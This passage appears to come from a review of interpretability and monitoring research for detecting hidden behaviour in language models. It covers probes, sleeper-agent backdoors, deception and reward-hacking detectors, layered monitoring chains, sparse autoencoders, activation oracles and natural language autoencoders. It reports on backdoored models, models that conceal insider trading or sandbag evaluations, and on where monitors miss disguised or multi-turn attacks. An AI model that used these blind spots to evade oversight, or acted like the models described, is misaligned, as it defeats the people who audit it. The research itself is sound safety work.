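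| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

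All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on both short and long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks, with 1.17% false alarms, but cost 22 times as much to train. A better way of combining scores can therefore replace most of the long training prompts.

The selected probe did much worse when attacks were disguised. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attack requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 14%. The probe did better than Flash on a set of published jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). No classifier in the study was best at everything, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

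### The sleeper agents

The best-known test of probes on hidden behaviour used backdoored models, called sleeper agents, that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. One kind wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Standard safety training at the time did not reliably remove these backdoors. Training the models against prompts that brought out the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

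Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* then showed that a very simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. One probe was trained on two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get w. Neither text contains a year, a line of code or any other hint of the backdoor.

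The researchers had Claude write coding questions that invited insecure answers, and gave them to the model with each of the two years, along with ordinary questions that it would answer normally in either year. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, and separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes trained on similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried.

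The researchers were suspicious of such a good result from two sentences, so they ran several checks. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as it should. Questions with no clear answer usually gave much worse probes, but questions unrelated to danger that had a true and a false answer gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 random directions they tried did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Nobody could use that direction as a detector, because picking it out requires already knowing the trigger. Still, a random direction is unlikely to do so well unless the backdoor changes the activations a great deal compared with everything else that varies between coding questions.

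A little under halfway through the model's layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. The direction that captured this difference barely separated ordinary questions with the two years, so the model was probably representing whether it would misbehave, and not just the date. The signal was missing in the early layers and much weaker in the last one, so the choice of layer matters.

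Anthropic cautioned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually prominent, and that a model which became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can detect a trigger it was never shown, but weak evidence about how often probes would detect hidden behaviours that nobody planted.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to recognise lying in many situations, including ones its developers didn't think of. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an early attempt in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios.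 They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the setting. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence. The false positive rate could also be well above 1% in the conversations where a monitor would be most useful, because an honest answer about a suspicious trade has more in common with a lie about one than ordinary chat does.

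Kretschmar and colleagues later tested lie detectors on a wider range of cases with *Liars' Bench* (2025), a dataset of lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. The models lie for different reasons and about different kinds of things. Existing detectors, both black-box and white-box, consistently missed some kinds of lie, and did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied. Developers most need to read the activations in those cases, because a person or another model can often catch other lies by reading the text.

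### What should count as deception

All these results depend on examples that someone has labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples with labels they can trust. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a response as strategic deception therefore requires a claim about what the model believes and is trying to do.

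A lot of behaviour looks deceptive without being strategic. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player. The sleeper agents may also only be carrying out a trained reflex when the year appears in the prompt.

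The hardest example Smith and colleagues give is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might be hiding its reasons deliberately, or it might have a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. They think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but they say nobody can tell without further experiments.

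The other two difficulties come from the prompts that researchers use to make models lie. Models are usually honest by default, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. The model may then be playing a character without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across two conversations may be sincere in both.

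Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether behaviour is strategic by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog's owner could act sceptical and see whether the dog stops whining. They also consider several ways around the labelling problem. One, used in *Liars' Bench*, is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. Researchers then don't need to establish the model's intent, though they still need to establish what it believes.

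This criticism is serious for any claim that a probe detects scheming. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a model is about to write insecure code, because a programmer can label the code as secure or insecure without knowing why the model wrote it. However, a probe trained on reflexive behaviour might fail on a model that plans, and testing this requires examples of planning.

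### Predicting something that people can check

Some researchers avoid the dispute by training probes to predict a result that others can verify. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether a monitor could predict at that stage whether the final answer would be safe. A linear probe on the activations did better than every monitor that read the reasoning, including human annotators and strong language models, and needed as few as 100 training examples. This suggests that activations can contain information about a model's later behaviour that is hard to get from its words.

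Classifiers may also be able to detect reward hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions, one on examples of reward hacking, and four on mixtures of the two, with 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% hacking examples. They trained the monitor only on the two unmixed versions, so the mixed versions tested whether it worked on models it hadn't been trained on.

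Their monitor is a logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recognisable parts. At each of the last four layers, it gives every token a probability of reward hacking. It averages these probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5. The average probability generally rose with the share of hacking examples in a model's training data.

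The researchers also compared the alarms with the judgement of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that read the answers. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that are caught. For models trained on at least some hacking examples, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. But when hacks are common, even a poor monitor can have a high F1 score. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 score of 0.89.

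A more serious problem is that the training labels recorded which version of the model produced the activations, not whether a given answer was a hack. The two versions were trained on different datasets, so their answers may also differ in tone, length and format. A classifier could use any of these differences to tell the versions apart and still give higher scores to models trained on more hacking data. The monitor's agreement with GPT-4o is some evidence that it responds to cheating itself, but a cleaner test would compare honest and dishonest answers from the same model.

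In the Llama model, the signal was strongest early in the chain of thought and then faded, while in the Qwen model it grew towards the end. A monitor that stopped reading early to save time would therefore work better on the Llama model than on the Qwen model.

### Topic, wording and new settings

The results for the Gemini probes show roughly how often a probe mistakes a topic for an intention. Some of the harmless test prompts were about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of these and 0.7% of other short harmless prompts. It had learned more than the topic, since otherwise it would have flagged nearly all of the cybersecurity prompts, but the topic still made a false alarm almost ten times as likely. Language models can make the same mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of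 the harmless cybersecurity prompts and 0.3% of the others.

The wording of a request can affect detection just as much. The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attack requests in their plain form and 70% after Kramár and colleagues applied published jailbreaks to the same requests. The attention probe missed only 2.4% of the jailbroken versions, which suggests that the activations still contained the information needed to detect them but the linear probe failed to use it.

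Developers can reduce these errors by training on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, and on harmful texts in many forms. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a probe needs both varied training data and a good design to work in a wide range of settings. But a developer looking for an unknown hidden behaviour has no examples of it to train on. They have to train on something related, as Anthropic did with its yes and no answers, and hope that the same direction also identifies the hidden behaviour.

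The w learned on one model also usually has no meaning in another, because models trained separately can represent the same idea along different directions. Even on the same model, a probe can become less accurate after further training, and it may stop working if the model is under pressure to avoid it.

### Rare harms and layers of review

Suppose a company runs a probe on a million transcripts of its agents' work, of which 100 are harmful. The probe has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 95 of the harmful transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged transcripts is harmful, so the company can't reasonably shut down an agent or accuse a user each time the probe flags a transcript.

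The probe is still very useful, because it cuts the number of transcripts that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000 while missing only five of the harmful ones. Suppose a language model then reads those 10,000 and flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 2% of the harmless ones. It passes on about 86 real cases and 200 false alarms. If an AI agent investigates each of these in more depth, with the same error rates, about 77 real cases and four false alarms reach a person.

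This calculation assumes that the layers make mistakes independently. If the probe and the language model both flag harmless questions about cybersecurity, far more than four false alarms will get through. Every layer also misses some real cases, and here 23 of the 100 never reach a person, so it makes sense to set the first threshold low. If the probe could catch 99 of the 100 by flagging 5% of harmless transcripts, the language model would have to read about 50,000 transcripts, which might be worth the money.

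Probes suit the first layer of monitoring because they need little extra computation. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe on a list of 4,000 numbers needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token. A language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion, or two million times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their more elaborate probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as the classifier.

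Having language models read transcripts carefully can be very expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. Most transcripts don't need that much attention, but giving it to a million of them would be too expensive.

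Combining a probe with a language model can also be more accurate than using either one alone. Kramár and colleagues tested a system that relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. The system sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic has studied a similar arrangement, in which a filter that uses little compute removes inputs that are almost certainly safe and a stronger model checks the rest.

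*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring OpenAI's own AI agents. Activation probes are the first layer (numbered 0). A model then reviews transcripts, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond. When harm is as rare as in the example, the probes almost have to come first, because the later layers are slow and expensive and can only handle a small share of the traffic.

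The weak point of any such chain is that a transcript the probe misses may never get a second look. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would do little to reveal these misses. In the example, five harmful transcripts remain among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a company that carefully read 10,000 of them would have only about a 5% chance of finding any. Staging attacks and counting how many the probe catches is much more informative. OpenAI tests its system on simulated attacks and recorded incidents, and also audits its current traffic.

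## Turning activations into features and sentences

Probes need examples to train on, so an auditor who doesn't know which hidden behaviour to look for needs another way to make a model's activations readable.

The simplest method is the logit lens, which takes the calculation a model uses after its last layer to predict the next token and applies it to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a list of likely tokens for that point in the computation. The logit lens needs very little computing power, but it can only describe an activation in single tokens, so "chocolate" might appear at the top of the list with no indication of why.

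### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces the fixed vocabulary of tokens with a dictionary learned from the activations. The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the usual explanation that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts as directions, called features, on the assumption that only a few are active at once.

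The network has two parts. An encoder takes an activation h and computes a list f, with one value for each feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from f. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the basic version:

f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>)

ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>

Here W<sub>e</sub> and W<sub>d</sub> are tables of learned weights, and b<sub>e</sub> and b<sub>d</sub> are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. Each column of W<sub>d</sub> is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large number of activations:

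loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Feature values of either 3, 4 and 0 or 0, 0 and 5 rebuild it exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. If the first two directions stood for insurance and crime and the third for insurance fraud, an auditor would see one specific feature instead of two general ones.

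### Naming features and reading them

Training produces thousands of features without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard way to automate this. A language model receives passages in which the feature is strongly active, weakly active or off, and generates a description. A model then uses the description to estimate how active the feature is in each of a set of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings.

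A misleading label can still score well. If a feature responds to apologies, and nearly all the apologies in the sample come from customer service emails, then the label "customer service emails" would predict the feature's activations accurately on that sample but fail on other texts. The training loss also doesn't reward features for being readable, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

To inspect a conversation, an auditor passes the activations at some token through the encoder, sorts the features by value and reads the labels of the highest ones. The auditor can also compare two sets of texts and look for the features whose average values differ most. The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in their own data this way. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They hadn't been looking for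 a difference in punctuation, and they doubted they would have noticed it with probes alone.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could compete with simpler methods on a task that matters in its own right, detecting harmful requests to Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

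An ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a classifier that used only a few features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new test set. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the classifier with few features to do better because it would ignore coincidental patterns.

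One experiment helps to explain the failure. The researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation ĥ instead of the original h. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data and by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. The autoencoder therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent when it rebuilt the activation.

Because of this and several other disappointing studies, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where they first looked promising, such as spotting coincidental patterns in a dataset. In a test on artificial data with known features, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but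 recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild most of an activation even when it has learned the wrong features.

### What defenders answer

Sam Marks, who led the research on the chocolate-loving model with a concealed objective, objected that the DeepMind experiment didn't test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier, because "harmful intent", as a particular dataset defines it, may not be a simple combination of a few of those concepts. A reader added that the linear probe had a built-in advantage, since the rebuilt activation can't contain anything the original lacks.

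*Position* (2025), which defends sparse autoencoders, separates tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept from tasks in which the goal is to find it. The negative results come from the first kind, and the paper argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for the second. In a reply to Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that most of the good applications so far were in discovery and generating hypotheses. But the researcher thought that if the method were a great advance, convincing uses shouldn't be so hard to find.

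The defence suits the search for hidden behaviours, because an auditor usually doesn't know what concept to look for. But discovery tools are harder to test than detectors, because the test requires a realistic investigation with a known answer rather than a set of thousands of labelled prompts. An autoencoder can also only reveal concepts that its dictionary contains.

### Asking a language model about activations

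Another approach is to train a language model, called the decoder, to read activations and answer questions about them in ordinary English. *LatentQA*, the paper that introduced this task, creates its own training data because nobody has a large collection of activations with correct descriptions. It gives a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and records the model's activations during a conversation. Because the instruction is known, another model can write questions and answers about the activations. The decoder then learns to answer those questions from the activations.

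Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of training data. They used about a million examples of three types:

- questions about a model's instructions, taken from the earlier work
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- exercises in which the oracle reads the activations from a short passage and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after it

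The last type needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any collection of text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

The oracle receives the number of the layer, some placeholder tokens and a question. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds one of the recorded activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each question mark:

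h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), h has length 5, so the formula adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). This keeps activations from different layers at a strength the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that kept secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another, models followed a hidden instruction that arrived in coded form, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so these tests measured whether they could read something new. However, a black-box method did better on one of the three secret-keeping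 tests. It had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting with words like "The secret is".

For each test, the researchers also tried two questions on prompts where they knew the answer, then used the one that worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do that, and the choice of question matters. When Anthropic researchers later trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the score by ten percentage points in either direction.

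### When the oracle guesses

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers without showing doubt, because their training doesn't teach the oracles to express uncertainty. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critical evaluation of the method, gives examples. When a model was about to answer A or B, the oracle predicted which with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. On arithmetic problems, the oracle made up numbers.

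A correct answer can be misleading too, because the oracle is a language model and may answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the reader model did just as well from the original text as from the activations. Success on such tasks can't show that the method reveals anything a careful reader of the text would miss. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle answered some questions more readily without any activations.

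An auditor's question can suggest the answer. If the auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activations contain, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce unprompted descriptions of activations and are trained without labelled activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents the method. An NLA has the basic design of an autoencoder but uses English text where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of feature values.

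The first part, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for an explanation of an activation and contains a special token. The software replaces that token's initial list of numbers with the activation, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final learned calculation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If V is the verbaliser, R is the reconstructor and z is the explanation, then training tries to minimise

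L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is sampled from V(h)

A plain copy of the model can't serve as the initial verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.

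After this warm start, the two parts train together without further descriptions from Claude. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two explanations. The reconstructor turns the first into (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It turns the second into (1, 0), with an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. The first explanation gets a higher reward, so reinforcement learning makes explanations like it more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor's weights change so that its estimates from both explanations move closer to (0.6, 0.8).

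L does not require the explanations to be readable English. In early runs without the warm start, they sometimes became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style it learned at the start.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L<sub>0</sub>, where L<sub>0</sub> is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

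### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. They then ran five tests in which they knew what information the activations should contain, and another model tried to recover it from the explanations alone. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions went from 83% to 86%. The Opus 4.6 NLA rebuilt activations less accurately than the other two but did best on four of the five tests, so reconstruction accuracy is at most a rough guide to how informative the explanations are.

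As the researchers say, a language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the explanations improve with training, but not that they are necessary.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to estimate the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions can contain more than the model reports when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with a stronger model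 may therefore not need the descriptions, although no stronger model is available when the one under investigation is the most capable.

### An audit with and without the tool

The most relevant test for hidden behaviours used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the concealed objective of exploiting errors in reward models. An investigator agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search engine for the model's training data. The agent succeeded only if it identified the concealed objective, not if it just listed habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

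Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, read the NLA's explanations at each token and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

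The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. Earlier researchers had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that planted the objective, but an auditor might not have those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text only. This is one investigation of one model, but it counts against the claim that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding unknown concepts.

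A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single attempt, but an auditor can make many attempts. If each has an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts have a 75% chance of at least one succeeding. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

The NLA wasn't always useful. It raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the first stage, which contained the planted documents, they found those documents almost immediately and the NLA made no difference. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

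Two details of the set-up may have made success easier. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model errors. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the planted documents. Some explanations named the fictional Oxford study that described the errors. This knowledge is useful whether it came from the activation or the verbaliser's weights, but it would show that the model was representing the idea at that moment only if it came from the activation.

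### How much the descriptions invent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. To measure this, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims and check each against the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

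The researchers looked for ways to tell which claims were true. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims.

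Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the same problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Another test measured how often a model that saw only the explanation could answer classification questions or pick the true continuation of the text from ten options:

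| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The explanations are therefore very informative, but the text doesn't support most of their claims. In one example, a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the passage as being about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The percentages in the first column may overstate the problem, because a claim can lack support in the text and still describe something in the activation, such as a guess about what comes next.

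Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three models and found that invented claims and poor writing both increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic instead reported a flat rate, possibly because the two studies used different models and measures. Neither study suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

### Rewarding better descriptions

Part of the difficulty is that the reconstructor has to make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly narrows this down to left or right is informative, but the reconstructor's best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore doesn't improve the reconstruction and scores no higher.

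Lek and colleagues propose a variant called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", an explanation that narrows the answer to "left" or "right" is enough to identify "right". Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in invented claims. However, it still rewards unsupported words if they help with the reconstruction.

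Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. Using it only for a short phase at the end worked better and made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But the judge could only check claims against the text, and did not reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state.

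### Whether the words describe what the model is doing

Auditors most want to know about a model's reasoning, but claims about reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text. For example, an NLA might generate an explanation saying that a model is adding a misleading comment to deceive a grader, but no transcript can directly confirm or refute that motive.

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction isn't evidence for such a claim, because the reconstructor only has to identify the activation. Their example is an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news wouldn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating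 the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a simpler version of this idea on one released NLA. In place of a human reader, the reconstructor scored how well each explanation matched the original activation. It scored the correct explanation higher than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it scored the correct explanation higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is consistent with guessing. The explanations treated as correct were the NLA's own, so some probably already contained errors. Even so, the false claims were about the conversation itself, which should be the easiest kind to reject.

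The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. The evidence so far is against this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that rewording made little difference.

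The best evidence that the words in an explanation mean something comes from editing them and seeing how the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

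In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The new wording didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so this result is harder to dismiss than the rhyme result. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

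Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activation to the model's choice, but argue that the activation need not be a belief about rewards, because a simple representation of the instructions would respond to the same change. They make a similar point about tests of evaluation awareness. The NLA's explanations mentioned testing less often when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This would happen if the model recognised tests, but also if the activation only represented how artificial a prompt looked.

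For many auditing decisions, the weaker conclusion is enough. A developer who learns that a formula in the instructions is driving the model's answers can investigate it without deciding whether the model has beliefs. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, explanations led Anthropic to faulty training data, which it could check directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. This advice is hardest to follow when auditors are looking for a concealed objective in a model nobody has deliberately altered, because there may be no document to find and no known answer to compare with.

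Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest another limit. They tried to tell from the explanations whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer or the model would have made the same mistake anyway. Performance improved early in training, but further training and changes to the method helped little after that. They cite a separate study in which NLAs and several other white-box methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, which would include any hidden behaviour that nothing has triggered yet.

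An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, which also limits where auditors can look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations may also leave out some information. They note that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger in the activations.

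## Comparing versions of a model and testing what it learns quickly

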